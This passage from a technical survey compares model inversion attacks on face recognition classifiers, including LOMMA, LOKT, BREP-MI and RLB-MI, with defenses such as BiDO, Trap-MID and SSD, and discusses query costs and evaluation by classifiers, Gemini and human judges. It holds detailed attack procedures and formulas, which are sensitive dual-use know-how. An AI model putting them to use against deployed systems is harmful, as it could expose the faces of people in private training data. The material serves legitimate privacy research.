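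| IR152, KED-MI, public images from FFHQ | 52.9% | 67.7% | 64.1% | 77.3% |
| VGG16, KED-MI | 74.0% | 89.1% | 82.0% | 90.3% |
| VGG16 with BiDO, KED-MI | 42.8% | 64.3% | 49.3% | 70.5% |
| VGG16, GMI | 19.1% | 69.7% | 51.7% | 77.6% |
| VGG16 with BiDO, GMI | 5.2% | 55.8% | 23.9% | 62.1% |

The new loss accounts for most of the gain in nearly every row. In the first row, adding students to the new loss gains less than half a point more. Students help more when the rest of the attack is weaker. They add nearly 10 points to the result with the new loss when the public images come from FFHQ, and 21 points with GMI on face.evoLVe, another face recognition network.

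Against BiDO, the new loss alone raised KED-MI's attack accuracy by 22 points and GMI's by 51. Adding student models raised each by another 6. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BiDO is "rather ineffective" against LOMMA. That fairly describes how much the defended model leaks, but LOMMA also did better against the undefended VGG16. BiDO's advantage over the undefended model shrank from 31 points to 20 with KED-MI and went from 14 to 15 with GMI. Using student models without the new loss did not reduce that advantage with either attack.

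### LOMMA against four defenses

Liu and Chen later ran LOMMA against four defenses. For each defense, they trained five VGG16 classifiers on 64-by-64-pixel CelebA images and averaged the results.

| Training | Test accuracy | GMI | LOMMA with GMI | KED-MI | LOMMA with KED-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 86.2% | 14.3% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 79.5% |
| MID | 77.9% | 9.9% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 67.7% |
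| BiDO | 79.0% | 4.9% | 53.9% | 34.8% | 63.6% |
| NegLS | 82.0% | 7.8% | 48.9% | 32.5% | 77.7% |
| Trap-MID | 81.4% | 0.2% | 41.6% | 9.2% | 61.3% |

With KED-MI as the base attack, LOMMA cut NegLS's advantage over the undefended model from 24 points to 2 and Trap-MID's from 47 to 18. MID's advantage grew from 3 points to 12, although its lower test accuracy may explain part of that. With GMI as the base, the advantage grew for all four defenses, mainly because plain GMI had done so badly even against the undefended model.

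Trap-MID was even less effective on a larger network, ResNet-152. KED-MI scored 0.6% against it, but LOMMA scored 69.9%, compared with 90.2% without a defense. LOMMA was not designed for Trap-MID, so it is a fixed attack that happens to work well against this defense. It does not work as well against every defense. In Tran and colleagues' tests, MIDRE lowered LOMMA's score considerably.

Liu and Chen attribute Trap-MID's weakness to distillation. The students train on ordinary public photographs without the planted triggers, so they do not learn how the target responds to a trigger. The target then classifies a face with person 12's trigger as person 12, but the students do not. Researchers had already used distillation in the same way to remove backdoors, malicious triggers that an attacker hides in a model.

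Results from Liu and Chen's detector support this account. The detector flagged more than 89% of the images from LOMMA with GMI as containing a trigger, yet the evaluation classifier recognized the right person in 42% of all the images. Many reconstructions must therefore have contained both the trigger and a good likeness, as one would expect when the loss is averaged over a target that responds to triggers and students that do not.

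The visibility of the triggers also affected LOMMA much less than PLG-MI. Reducing the blend ratio from 0.05 to 0.03 had nearly stopped PLG-MI, but it lowered the score of LOMMA with KED-MI only from 71% to 65%.

Liu and Chen did not test LOMMA's loss and students separately, however, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the students. A loss that avoids saturation is probably not enough by itself to break the standard Trap-MID models, since PLG-MI has one and still failed against them. But the new loss may explain most of LOMMA's success against NegLS, since PLG-MI scored 89.4% against the same NegLS models without any students.

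Combining Trap-MID with NegLS lowered the score of LOMMA with KED-MI to 42.5%, well below its score against either defense alone. The combination also lowered test accuracy to 77.1%.

### Replacing the target when only labels are visible

A label-only attacker cannot follow the target's gradients. Most small changes to an image don't change its top label, so the label gives no direction for improving the image. The label-only attack BREP-MI searches by trial and error. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) proposes LOKT, which instead uses the labels to train surrogate models. The attacker has the surrogates' weights, so they can run any white-box attack on them.

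The obvious way to train a surrogate is to have the target label public photographs, but this gives the surrogate hardly any examples of private people whom few strangers resemble. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how uneven the labels can be. The study used a GAN trained on CelebA to generate 20,000 faces, then labeled them with a recognition model that can identify 8,631 people. The model assigned no faces to 65.9% of those people and at least five to only 9%. Generating twice as many faces barely helped, because most of the new ones were assigned to people who already had many.

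LOKT avoids much of this problem by training a generator to produce faces for every private class:

1. **Training the generator and a classifier.** The attacker asks the generator for a face of person y, and the target labels the result ỹ. Early in training the two seldom match. A discriminator learns to tell generated faces from public photographs, and a classifier attached to it learns to predict ỹ. The generator learns to produce faces that the discriminator accepts as real and the classifier assigns to y.
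2. **Training more surrogates.** The classifier can already serve as a surrogate. For better results, the attacker generates 500 faces for each person, has the target label them, and trains three DenseNets on them.
3. **Attacking the surrogates.** The attacker runs PLG-MI on the three DenseNets, using the generator from the first step. The target plays no part in this search.

The losses in the first step, apart from constant weights, are

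$$\mathcal{L}_{D,C} = -\mathbb{E}\log P(\text{real}\mid x_{\text{pub}}) - \mathbb{E}\log P(\text{fake}\mid x_{\text{gen}}) - \mathbb{E}\log P(\tilde{y}\mid x_{\text{gen}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{G} = \mathbb{E}\log P(\text{fake}\mid x_{\text{gen}}) - \mathbb{E}\log P(y\mid x_{\text{gen}})$$

where $\tilde{y} = T(x_{\text{gen}})$. The classifier learns the label that the target actually gave, and the generator is trained toward the label that the attacker asked for. The target's labels provide no gradients, so the generator gets its gradients from the classifier.

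Nguyen and colleagues compared ways of training a surrogate by running KED-MI on each resulting model. Attack accuracy was 5.9% for a surrogate trained on labeled public photographs, 9.6% after they made the classes more balanced, and 42.1% for LOKT's classifier.

The surrogate never sees the target's confidence, so Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the two networks' confidence agrees, using 500,000 generated faces and a target whose scores they could read. When the surrogate was more than 90% confident, the target was seldom unsure. They attribute this to neural networks learning general patterns before odd cases. On this account, faces that clearly show a person's typical features are easy for both networks, so both become confident about them, and the surrogate takes much longer to fit the faces that the target is unsure about.

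### LOKT's results

The table compares LOKT with BREP-MI and two white-box attacks on the target itself. The classifiers were trained on CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels, and the undefended VGG16 is the counterpart of the BiDO model.

| Target model | BREP-MI (labels only) | LOKT (labels only) | KED-MI (white-box) | PLG-MI (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet64, undefended | 73.9% | 93.9% | 81.1% | 99.0% |
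| VGG16, undefended | 57.4% | 87.3% | 74.1% | 97.0% |
| BiDO | 37.4% | 60.7% | 42.8% | 87.5% |
| MID | 39.2% | 60.3% | | |

An attacker with access only to labels did 18 points better against BiDO than KED-MI did with access to all the weights. A defense can therefore seem safer when tested against an older white-box attack than it is against a newer attack with far less access.

LOKT did not bypass BiDO. BiDO lowered PLG-MI's score by 9 points when the attack had white-box access to the target's weights, and by 27 when it used LOKT's surrogates. The white-box result is the better lower bound on what the BiDO model leaks. LOKT is mainly useful for estimating how much protection remains if the model's owner keeps its weights and confidence scores secret.

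All the CelebA models in the table are small by current standards. In a single test at 128 by 128 pixels, LOKT scored 70.6% against an undefended ResNet-152. That was 20 points higher than BREP-MI but well below the 92.1% LOKT scored against IR152 at the lower resolution.

LOKT needs about 12.7 million queries for a model that recognizes 1,000 people, compared with roughly 18 million for BREP-MI. Li and colleagues estimate that a commercial face recognition query costs $0.001 or more, which would make the attack cost at least $12,700. So many queries would also be easy for the provider to notice.

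An attacker who can read the scores needs far fewer queries. SMILE, Li and colleagues' own attack, trains its surrogate on 2,500. It starts from a face recognition model that someone else has trained and updates only the last two layers, so that training on the small dataset cannot degrade the general facial features the model has learned. To get more from the rare classes, it trains three versions of those layers with an objective that favors different outputs. A white-box attack on this surrogate produces a starting point, and SMILE then refines the face with about 1,000 further queries per person to the real target.

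### What a student can copy from a defended model

Neither LOMMA's tests on BiDO nor Liu and Chen's experiments attacked student models without the target, so what passes from a defended model to its student must largely be inferred.

One limit follows from how students learn. A student's only link to the private photographs X is through the target T. If the public images and the randomness in training are independent of those photographs, the data processing inequality gives

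$$I(X;S) \le I(X;T)$$

so the student S cannot hold more information about the photographs than the target does. If MID or BiDO has really removed a facial detail, distillation cannot bring it back. When an attack on a surrogate alone succeeds, the target's answers must have contained enough to reconstruct the face. A failure is less informative, because the attacker may have chosen the wrong images to query.

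Students trained on the target's scores probably copy its overconfidence too. Zhang, Lan and colleagues found that BiDO and NegLS models are overconfident about people who were not in their training data, and the public photographs used for distillation show such people. This may be one reason why students alone did not reduce BiDO's advantage. An attacker could try to avoid the problem by raising the temperature of the target's scores before training the student.

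LOKT trains its surrogates only on the target's predicted labels, so they cannot copy the target's confidence directly. A defense that changes the target's confidence scores but never its top label would therefore not affect LOKT. The surrogates could still become overconfident, because they learn to assign each generated face entirely to one person, even if the resemblance is slight.

The student need not copy the target's gradients. Distillation matches outputs on a limited set of images, and two networks can give the same outputs on those images while their outputs change differently in between. A student of a NegLS model may therefore lack the target's unstable gradients. A student may also avoid the effect of RoLSS, which removes a skip connection from the target, because the attacker can give the student an ordinary architecture with all its skip connections. Such a student should be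 much easier to attack than the target if RoLSS mostly weakens gradients, but should also be hard to attack if RoLSS mostly changes what the network learns about faces. Attacking only the student, and comparing the results with those for a student of an undefended model, would help distinguish these explanations.

As Liu and Chen argue, triggers should not pass to a student that learns only from ordinary photographs. LOKT could be more exposed to them because it trains on generated faces and rewards its generator for faces that its classifier assigns to the requested person. If the generator produced part of a trigger, the target would give the image the trigger's label, the classifier would learn the pattern, and the generator would then produce more of it.

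## Attacks that see only scores or labels

LOKT attacks a label-only target by training surrogate models and searching on those. Other attacks search on the target itself. They adjust a generator's latent code, as PPA does, but the attacker must infer from the target's scores or labels which way to move it.

An attacker who sees scores could estimate the gradient by slightly changing each number in the code and recording how person 12's score changes. With StyleGAN2's 512 numbers, one step would take 513 queries and a search of 50 steps about 26,000. PPA runs 200 such searches per person, so imitating it this way would take about 5 million queries, far more than the attacks below need.

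### Searching with scores

MIRROR (Shengwei An et al., 2022) uses a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of codes, generates an image from each and reads the target's score for person 12. It then mixes and randomly alters the best codes to make the next population.

Altered codes can leave the range in which the generator produces natural faces. Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *MIBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defenses, saw artifacts in MIRROR's images and thought this was the likely cause. The artifacts disappeared when they searched over StyleGAN's random input vectors instead of its intermediate codes.

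C2FMI, which Zipeng Ye and co-workers published in 2023, adds a coarse first stage in which an inverse network maps a vector of scores to a latent code. A genetic search then refines this first guess. In MIBench, C2FMI took about half as long per person as MIRROR but reached only half of MIRROR's attack accuracy.

Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, proposed RLB-MI, which trains an agent to propose good codes. The agent receives a code s and answers with another code a, and the attack moves to a point between them:

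$$s' = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\,a$$

The reward depends on the target's probabilities. If $p_j(s)$ is the probability it gives person j for the image G(s), then

$$R = 2\log p_c(s') + 2\log p_c(a) + 8\log \max\{\epsilon,\; p_c(s') - \max_{j\neq c} p_j(s')\}$$

The last term rewards codes for which the target scores clearly higher than everyone else. With ε at $10^{-7}$, it stays at about −129 as long as another person scores higher than the target, so only the first two terms distinguish better codes from worse ones.

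In the main experiments, α was 0 and each episode lasted one step, so the new code was the agent's proposal. The agent therefore learned to propose a good code in a single step. Higher values of α keep more of the random starting code, which makes the images more varied but less accurate. The attacker trains a new agent for each person over 40,000 episodes, which takes at least 40,000 queries. Qiu and colleagues measured almost three hours of computing per person, compared with under three minutes for MIRROR.

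The next table gives Han and colleagues' results for undefended CelebA classifiers. BREP-MI, in the last column, sees only labels.

| Target model | KED-MI (white-box) | MIRROR | RLB-MI | BREP-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 70.3% | 41.3% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 76.5% | 57.0% | 80.4% | 72.9% |
| face.evoLVe | 74.1% | 53.0% | 79.3% | 72.1% |

RLB-MI beat a white-box attack on two of the three models. MIRROR did worse than BREP-MI despite having access to more information, but Han and colleagues ran both with the same simple GAN. In MIBench, where MIRROR used a StyleGAN generator, it beat BREP-MI 53% to 35% on a FaceScrub classifier. The ranking of search methods therefore depends partly on the generator.

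More queries did not always help RLB-MI. On a classifier of 50 people, attack accuracy peaked at about 25,000 episodes and then fell, which Han and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

### Searching with labels

A single label does not show how good a likeness is, but the labels of many nearby images do. If every small change to a code still produces a face that the target labels as person 12, the code lies well inside that person's region. If some changes produce other labels, the boundary is close. Kahla, Chen and colleagues, in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, built the first label-only attack, BREP-MI (2022), on this idea:

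1. **Finding a start.** The attacker generates random faces until the target labels one as person 12.
2. **Sampling a sphere.** The attacker picks 32 random directions, places a code at distance R from the current one in each direction, and asks the target to label the 32 images. R starts at 2.
3. **Moving away.** If some images get another label, the attacker moves the code away from their average direction. The attacker keeps the move only if the target still labels the new image as person 12, and otherwise samples the sphere again.
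4. **Enlarging the sphere.** If all 32 images get the label 12, the attacker saves the current code and multiplies R by 1.3.
5. **Stopping.** The search ends after 1,000 rounds without a successful sphere at the current radius. The result is the code with the largest successful sphere.

To write the third step as a formula, let $\Phi_c$ be 0 for a code whose image gets the label c and −1 for any other. With N random directions $u_n$ of length 1, the estimated direction and the update are

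$$\hat{M}_c(z,R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi_c(z + R\,u_n)\,u_n, \qquad z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\hat{M}_c(z,R)$$

where the step size η is R/3, up to a maximum of 3. Images inside the class contribute nothing, and each one outside pushes the code the opposite way.

Suppose a code has only two numbers, and the target labels an image as person 12 whenever their sum is above −1.5. The attacker starts at (0, 0) with R = 2 and tests four directions: right, up, left and down. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are inside, while (−2, 0) and (0, −2) are outside. The estimate is

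$$\hat{M} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[-(-1,0) - (0,-1)\big] = (0.25,\; 0.25)$$

With η = 2/3, the code moves to about (0.17, 0.17). The left and down points are still outside, so the attacker repeats the move and reaches (0.33, 0.33). Now all four points are inside, and R grows to 2.6. The attacker has used 14 queries, 12 for the points on three spheres and two to check the new codes. Without seeing any scores, the attacker moved the code along the steepest path away from the boundary.

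Kahla and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. Let M(z) be the margin, meaning the score for person 12 minus the highest other score, and let d be the number of entries in the code. For some constant K, the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient of the margin satisfies

$$\cos\angle \;\ge\; 1 - K\,\frac{M(z)^2\,(d-1)^2}{R^2\,\lVert\nabla M(z)\rVert^2}$$

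A larger sphere gives a more reliable direction, but for a nonlinear network, the guarantee improves only up to a certain radius and then worsens.

The search's progress on a small CelebA classifier shows why the attacker keeps enlarging the sphere:

| Radius reached | Share of people who reached it | Average rounds needed | Attack accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 37 | 23.0% |
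| 4.39 | 100% | 157 | 56.0% |
| 7.43 | 100% | 336 | 71.7% |
| 9.65 | 97% | 503 | 77.7% |
| 12.55 | 71% | 747 | 80.3% |
| 16.31 | 20% | 940 | 70.5% |

Overall attack accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 82.0% for KED-MI, which had full access to the weights. Kahla and colleagues suspect that the search fits noise in the target at the largest radii. An attacker would not have the evaluation classifier needed to tell when to stop.

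### The number of queries

Kahla and colleagues estimate that a representative image takes 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. This agrees with the table, where 336 to 503 rounds of 32 labels come to about 11,000 to 16,000 queries. An attacker who waited for the stopping rule would need at least 32,000 more, so the estimate fits an attacker who stops after a fixed number of queries.

Finding a starting face can take extra queries. If the target labels one random face in 100,000 as person 12, the attacker needs 100,000 queries on average before the search can begin. Han and colleagues object that for some people the attacker may never find a starting face. The uneven labels that Li and colleagues found make this a serious problem for large systems, where most people may have no generated face to start from. When starting faces do exist, the choice among them makes little difference. Three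 BREP-MI runs from different random starts scored within a point of each other.

The number of queries also depends on how many people the attacker wants to reconstruct. The last column below multiplies the queries per person by 1,000, except for LOKT, which trains for everyone at once, and SMILE, which uses the same 2,500 initial queries for all its targets. The figures for BREP-MI exclude the search for a starting point.

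| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries for one person | Queries for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLB-MI | Scores | 40,000 | 40 million |
| SMILE | Scores | 3,500 | 1 million |
| BREP-MI | Labels | 10,000 to 16,000 | 10 to 16 million |
| LOKT | Labels | 12.7 million | 12.7 million |

At $0.001 per query, BREP-MI would cost $10 to $16 for one person with a known start, about a thousandth of LOKT's cost.

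SMILE (2025) made score-based attacks much more efficient but did not solve the label-only problem. With only 2,500 labels from the target model, the attack has no starting image for most people, so Li and colleagues instead try to expose as many people as possible, whoever they are. The people most at risk are those to whom the target model assigns many of the initial faces.

*PPO-MI* (Shou, 2025) replaced RLB-MI's learning algorithm and reported 79.7% on a CelebA classifier with 20,000 queries, against 76.3% for RLB-MI with 40,000. The reduction in queries is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives 40,000 training episodes for both attacks.

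Other recent attacks target face recognition systems that compare two faces. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes an attacker who sees only a similarity score between a submitted image and the target person. The attack searches a small space of typical variations among public faces and needs no neural generator. *DiffMI* (2025) searches the codes of a diffusion model. Its best black-box version was nearly as accurate as the white-box version but needed more queries, and two coarser search methods produced no successful reconstructions.

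### What these attacks reveal about defenses

BREP-MI uses only the top label, so rounding the scores, hiding them, or changing them in any other way that keeps the same label on top does not affect it. Raising a defended model's temperature greatly helped PPA, but it would not change any labels, so BREP-MI's searches would stay the same.

Gradient-free attacks also help identify defenses that only disrupt gradients. Ordinary engineering can disrupt gradients by accident. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that the original PLG-MI attack got no usable gradients from palm-recognition classifiers stored as 8-bit integers. The paper notes that label-only attacks do not need the target's gradients.

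For adversarial examples, Athalye and colleagues treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. The sign is less reliable in model inversion, where attacks also differ in their generators and losses. The black-box attacks RLB-MI and LOKT both beat the white-box attack KED-MI on undefended models, where there is no defense to obscure the gradients.

A defense applied during training changes the weights, so it can also move the boundaries between people and hinder a label-only search. Kahla and colleagues tested this with MID on a VGG16 classifier for CelebA. At a weight of 0.001, MID lowered test accuracy from 89% to 82% but BREP-MI's score only from 63% to 62%. At 0.01, BREP-MI's score fell to 34% and test accuracy to 66%. KED-MI's score fell by about as much as BREP-MI's, from 69% to 39%, so the stronger setting probably removed information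 about the faces.

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a wider comparison in *Stealthy Shield Defense*. The next table shows attack accuracy against FaceScrub classifiers with the IR152 architecture, at 64 by 64 pixels.

| Training | Test accuracy | MIRROR | C2FMI | BREP-MI | LOKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.2% | 55.2% | 19.6% | 50.6% | 90.2% |
| MID | 95.5% | 38.0% | 0.2% | 36.2% | 61.8% |
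| BiDO | 95.3% | 34.4% | 13.2% | 33.6% | 82.2% |
| NegLS | 95.6% | 45.8% | 13.6% | 36.0% | 84.8% |
| TL-DMI | 95.8% | 39.2% | 7.0% | 30.4% | 91.6% |

All four defenses lowered BREP-MI's score by 14 to 20 points, so they do more than flatten gradients. But BiDO and NegLS lowered the score of LOKT, which had the same access, by at most 8 points, and TL-DMI didn't lower it at all. The labels from models with these three defenses therefore still contained most of the information an attacker needed, but BREP-MI failed to extract it. MID was the only defense that greatly reduced LOKT's score, by 28 points.

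The defenses did better on CelebA. LOKT scored 50.2% without a defense and between 30.8% and 43.0% with one, though the defended models' test accuracy was also more than 5 points lower. With VGG16 on FaceScrub, MIRROR scored slightly higher against NegLS (30.2%) than against the undefended model (29.0%).

### Purifier

Purifier and SSD change only a model's outputs, so an attacker who has the weights can bypass both, as Qiu and colleagues point out.

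*Purifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a filter designed mainly against *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular photograph was in the training set. Models tend to give higher confidence scores to photographs they trained on. The filter passes each vector of scores through a second network, trained to reproduce the scores of photographs outside the training set, and adds random noise. It also stores the scores of some training photographs and, when a query closely matches one, swaps the top two labels. It does this for just enough training photographs to lower training accuracy to test accuracy.

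Yang and colleagues tested Purifier against a model inversion attack that trains a network to reconstruct an individual photograph from its scores. Purifier raised the average squared pixel error of these reconstructions from 0.0114 to 0.0454 on a FaceScrub classifier. They did not test attacks that search for what a class looks like. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, explain that learning-based attacks can reproduce individual photographs, whereas searches through a GAN produce typical images of a class. Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks such as MIRROR, which rely on how the output changes from one image to the next.

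Zhuang and colleagues later ran such attacks on their own reimplementation of Purifier. The table shows results for an IR152 classifier trained on CelebA. They report no RLB-MI result for Purifier.

| Defense | Test accuracy | MIRROR | C2FMI | RLB-MI | BREP-MI | LOKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 18.0% | 5.8% | 44% | 26.8% | 50.2% |
| BiDO | 86.6% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 24% | 11.4% | 30.8% |
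| Purifier | 84.5% | 3.6% | 0.6% | | 22.8% | 40.2% |
| SSD | 87.1% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 21% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

Purifier nearly stopped the two genetic searches but lowered BREP-MI's success by only 4 points and LOKT's by 10. This fits its design, because it deliberately swaps labels only for queries that resemble stored training photographs, and an attacker's generated faces rarely do.

### Stealthy Shield Defense

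SSD also changes labels, and it does so mostly for images about which the model is unsure. For each image x with probabilities f(x), it works in three steps:

1. It draws a person y at random, with probabilities given by the softmax of f(x)/T. The temperature T is usually 0.1.
2. It looks up $q_y$, the model's average output for validation photographs of person y.
3. It returns the probabilities p that come closest to $q_y$ without moving too far from f(x):

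$$\min_{p}\; \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q_y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert p - f(x)\rVert_1 \le \varepsilon\, H(f(x))$$

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and H is the entropy, which is high when the model is unsure. The aim is to make all outputs for a given person look alike, so that an attacker cannot tell a slightly better face from a slightly worse one. Zhuang and colleagues express this as minimizing the information that the prediction carries about the image once the person is known, and prove that

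$$I(X;\hat{Y}\mid Y) = I(X;\hat{Y}) - I(\hat{Y};Y)$$

Lowering the left side therefore favors predictions that depend less on the image and more on the correct label, the same tradeoff that MID training is designed to make.

Take an example with 530 people and the FaceScrub settings (T = 0.1, ε = 0.5). If the model assigns 99% probability to person 12 for a real photograph of them and spreads the rest evenly, SSD draws person 12 about 97% of the time. The output can change by at most 0.06 in total, too little to alter the label. If the model assigns person 12 only 50% for an attacker's half-finished face, SSD draws person 12 only 22% of the time, and the output can change by 1.9 out of a possible 2. The attacker then usually receives the label of a random other person. A label-only search depends on faces near the boundary, where SSD's labels are least reliable.

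This explains why SSD cut BREP-MI and LOKT to under 2% on CelebA. On the FaceScrub model, which kept a test accuracy of 97.0%, it cut them to 9.2% and 15.8%. SSD was less effective against attacks that use scores. MIRROR still reached 32.2% on the FaceScrub model, slightly below its result against BiDO. RLB-MI reached 21% on CelebA, compared with 24% against BiDO, and with 100 images per test, that gap could easily be chance. RLB-MI may do relatively well because its many rewards average out some of SSD's randomness.

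In MIBench, Qiu and colleagues also found SSD especially effective against black-box and label-only attacks. All six designers of SSD worked on MIBench, so this is not independent confirmation.

### Adaptive attacks on the output filters

All these results come from fixed attacks. Yang and colleagues tested Purifier against an attacker who knew how it worked, but only for membership inference. Zhuang and colleagues describe an adaptive attack on SSD but did not run it. MIBench reports no adaptive attacks on Purifier or SSD.

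In the attack they describe, the attacker submits the same image repeatedly, counts the outputs and infers the original one. The example above suggests that this could work with few queries per image. In 20 queries, the half-finished face would get the label 12 about four times, while the expected count for any particular stranger's label would be 0.03. The most frequent label would usually be the true one, so BREP-MI could proceed with about 20 times its normal number of queries.

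Zhuang and colleagues propose to block this by computing the random choice from the image, so that the same image always gets the same answer. A hash that gives similar images the same value would extend this protection to slightly altered copies. It is an open question whether the hash would stop an attacker who averages over mirrored or differently cropped versions, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random resizings.

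*Robust Privacy* (2026) also hides small changes. It proposes giving all images in a neighborhood around each query the same released prediction, so a search gets no feedback from small adjustments. BREP-MI would be a natural test of this defense because it enlarges its sphere until some labels change, and so does not depend on small adjustments alone.

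## How success is scored

Nearly every attack accuracy so far depends on an evaluation classifier, usually an Inception-v3 network trained on the same private photographs as the target model. Other ways of scoring the same reconstructed images can give very different results and reverse the ranking of two defenses.

### Two ways to be wrong

The evaluation classifier assigns each image to one of the 530 people, with no option for "none of them". It may assign an image to person 12 because of a pattern it learned for that person, even if the face looks nothing like them. It may also misclassify a good likeness, for example because the image's style differs from that of the classifier's training photographs.

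Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, connect the first error to *Type I adversarial examples*. In the familiar kind of adversarial example, Type II, the image barely changes but the classifier's answer does. In a Type I example, the image changes so much that it shows something else, but the classifier's answer stays the same. Let x be a private photograph of person 12, x′ a reconstruction, and h an ideal judge of identity. A false positive then satisfies

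$$T(x') = T(x) = 12, \qquad h(x') \neq h(x)$$

which is also the definition of a Type I example. Attackers produce both in the same way, by adjusting an image until a fixed model gives it a high score. Adversarial examples often fool other networks trained on the same data for the same task, and the evaluation classifier is such a network. A second classifier therefore catches only the false matches that fail to transfer to it.

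### Asking people

In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues showed people a reconstruction next to four real photographs of the person it was meant to depict and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. Each study had 400 participants, who saw each comparison for up to 60 seconds. The FaceScrub studies used 4,240 reconstructions covering all 530 people, and the CelebA studies used 1,500 covering 300 people.

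When PPA attacked an undefended ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, the participants accepted 67.5% of the reconstructions and the evaluation classifier accepted 91.4%. The classifier accepted 92.5% of the images that the participants accepted and 89.0% of those they rejected, so its decisions were almost useless for predicting theirs.

To test whether the attack caused these false positives, Ho and colleagues labeled FFHQ portraits of other people with the names of random FaceScrub celebrities. The classifier's prediction matched the false name only 0.94% of the time, so it does not accept just any stranger as person 12. The result is weaker evidence that the rejected reconstructions contain adversarial patterns, because the attack searched for person 12's features and some of those images may be partial likenesses. Photographs of strangers whom the target model mistakes for person 12 would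 make a fairer comparison.

Ho and colleagues also tried evaluators that should be harder to fool.

| Evaluator | Attack accuracy | Share accepted of images that people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Inception-v3 | 91.4% | 89.0% |
| MaxViT, which has a different kind of architecture | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| Three classifiers combined | 75.6% | 71.7% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 68.4% | 63.1% |

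The last evaluator's attack accuracy almost equals the 67.5% of images that people accepted, but the evaluator often accepted different images. The figures imply that it accepted about 71% of the images people accepted and about 63% of those they rejected. An attack accuracy can therefore be right overall even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

Human judgments are also imperfect. In a later test, Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. The other 85 (28%) split two against two. Random guessing would have produced ties on 37.5%. With judgments this noisy, even an excellent evaluator would seem to accept many images that people reject.

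### A language model as the judge

The final version of the paper replaces the evaluation classifier with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that accepts images. Gemini receives a reconstruction and four photographs of the intended person, with instructions to allow for differences in aging, lighting, hairstyle and accessories, and outputs yes or no for a match. Gemini wasn't trained to classify these particular people, so patterns that fool the target model should be less likely to fool it.

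On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini correctly classified 93.8% of matching pairs and 95.6% of mismatched ones. Of the 215 reconstructions on which people agreed with one another, it accepted 95.2% of those they accepted and 22.9% of those they rejected. Judging 71,880 reconstructions cost about $21.

Ho and colleagues used Gemini to reassess 27 combinations of attack, target model and dataset, and found false-positive rates of up to 99% for the usual classifiers. This rate is the share of Gemini's rejections that the classifier accepts, so it is high whenever the classifier accepts nearly everything. When PLG-MI attacked a VGG16 model trained on CelebA, the classifier accepted 98.7% of the reconstructions and Gemini accepted 73.5%. The false-positive rate was 99.3%, but Gemini rejected only about 27% of the reconstructions that the classifier accepted. When PPA attacked a ResNet-101 model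 trained on FaceScrub, the false-positive rate was lower, at 83%, but Gemini rejected about 70% of the reconstructions that the classifier accepted.

Ho and colleagues conclude that attacks leak much less than researchers had reported, but how much less depends on whether Gemini or people judge the images. In the ResNet-18 test, people accepted 67.5% of PPA's images, while Gemini accepted only 28.2%. In the agreement test, Gemini accepted 95% of the images that people accepted. At that rate, it would have accepted at least 64% of PPA's images. The participants in the ResNet-18 test may have been more lenient than those in the agreement test. The agreement test also excluded the disputed images and mixed ten different setups, so its result may not apply to PPA.

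Gemini may also reject images because their style doesn't match. Ho and colleagues ran IF-GMI with a generator trained on MetFaces, a dataset of faces from works of art. People accepted 62.1% of the results, while Gemini accepted 1.6%. A face that looks painted can still reveal what someone looks like, so a strict yes-or-no test for the same person may miss some of the leaked information.

### How the scorer changes a defense's benefit

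Ho and colleagues also scored standard PPA against four defended ResNet-101 models trained on FaceScrub. One of the defenses, TTS, is a version of RoLSS that trains the network with all its skip connections, then fine-tunes it without the last ones. The final column comes from the earlier version of the paper.

| Model | Test accuracy | Usual classifier | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.9% | 84.7% | 28.7% | 74.3% |
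| RoLSS | 93.0% | 43.5% | 19.5% | 57.5% |
| TTS | 94.2% | 42.5% | 18.4% | 64.2% |
| TL-DMI | 92.5% | 34.2% | 25.1% | 74.9% |
| NegLS | 92.2% | 16.6% | 10.5% | 62.9% |

Under the usual classifier, TL-DMI lowers attack accuracy by 50.5 points. Under Gemini it lowers it by only 3.6 points, and under human judgment the attack succeeds slightly more often against the defended model than the undefended one. Some of this difference is inevitable, because attack accuracy starts lower under a strict scorer and any defense has less room to reduce it. But the relative reduction also falls, from 60% under the classifier to 13% under Gemini. The relative reduction for NegLS falls less, from 80% to 63%, but it is only 15% under human judgment.

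The ranking of the defenses also changes. TL-DMI ranks well ahead of RoLSS and TTS when the classifier does the scoring, but last when either Gemini or people do. Ho and Koh also helped design all three defenses, so the new scoring lowers the rank of one of their own.

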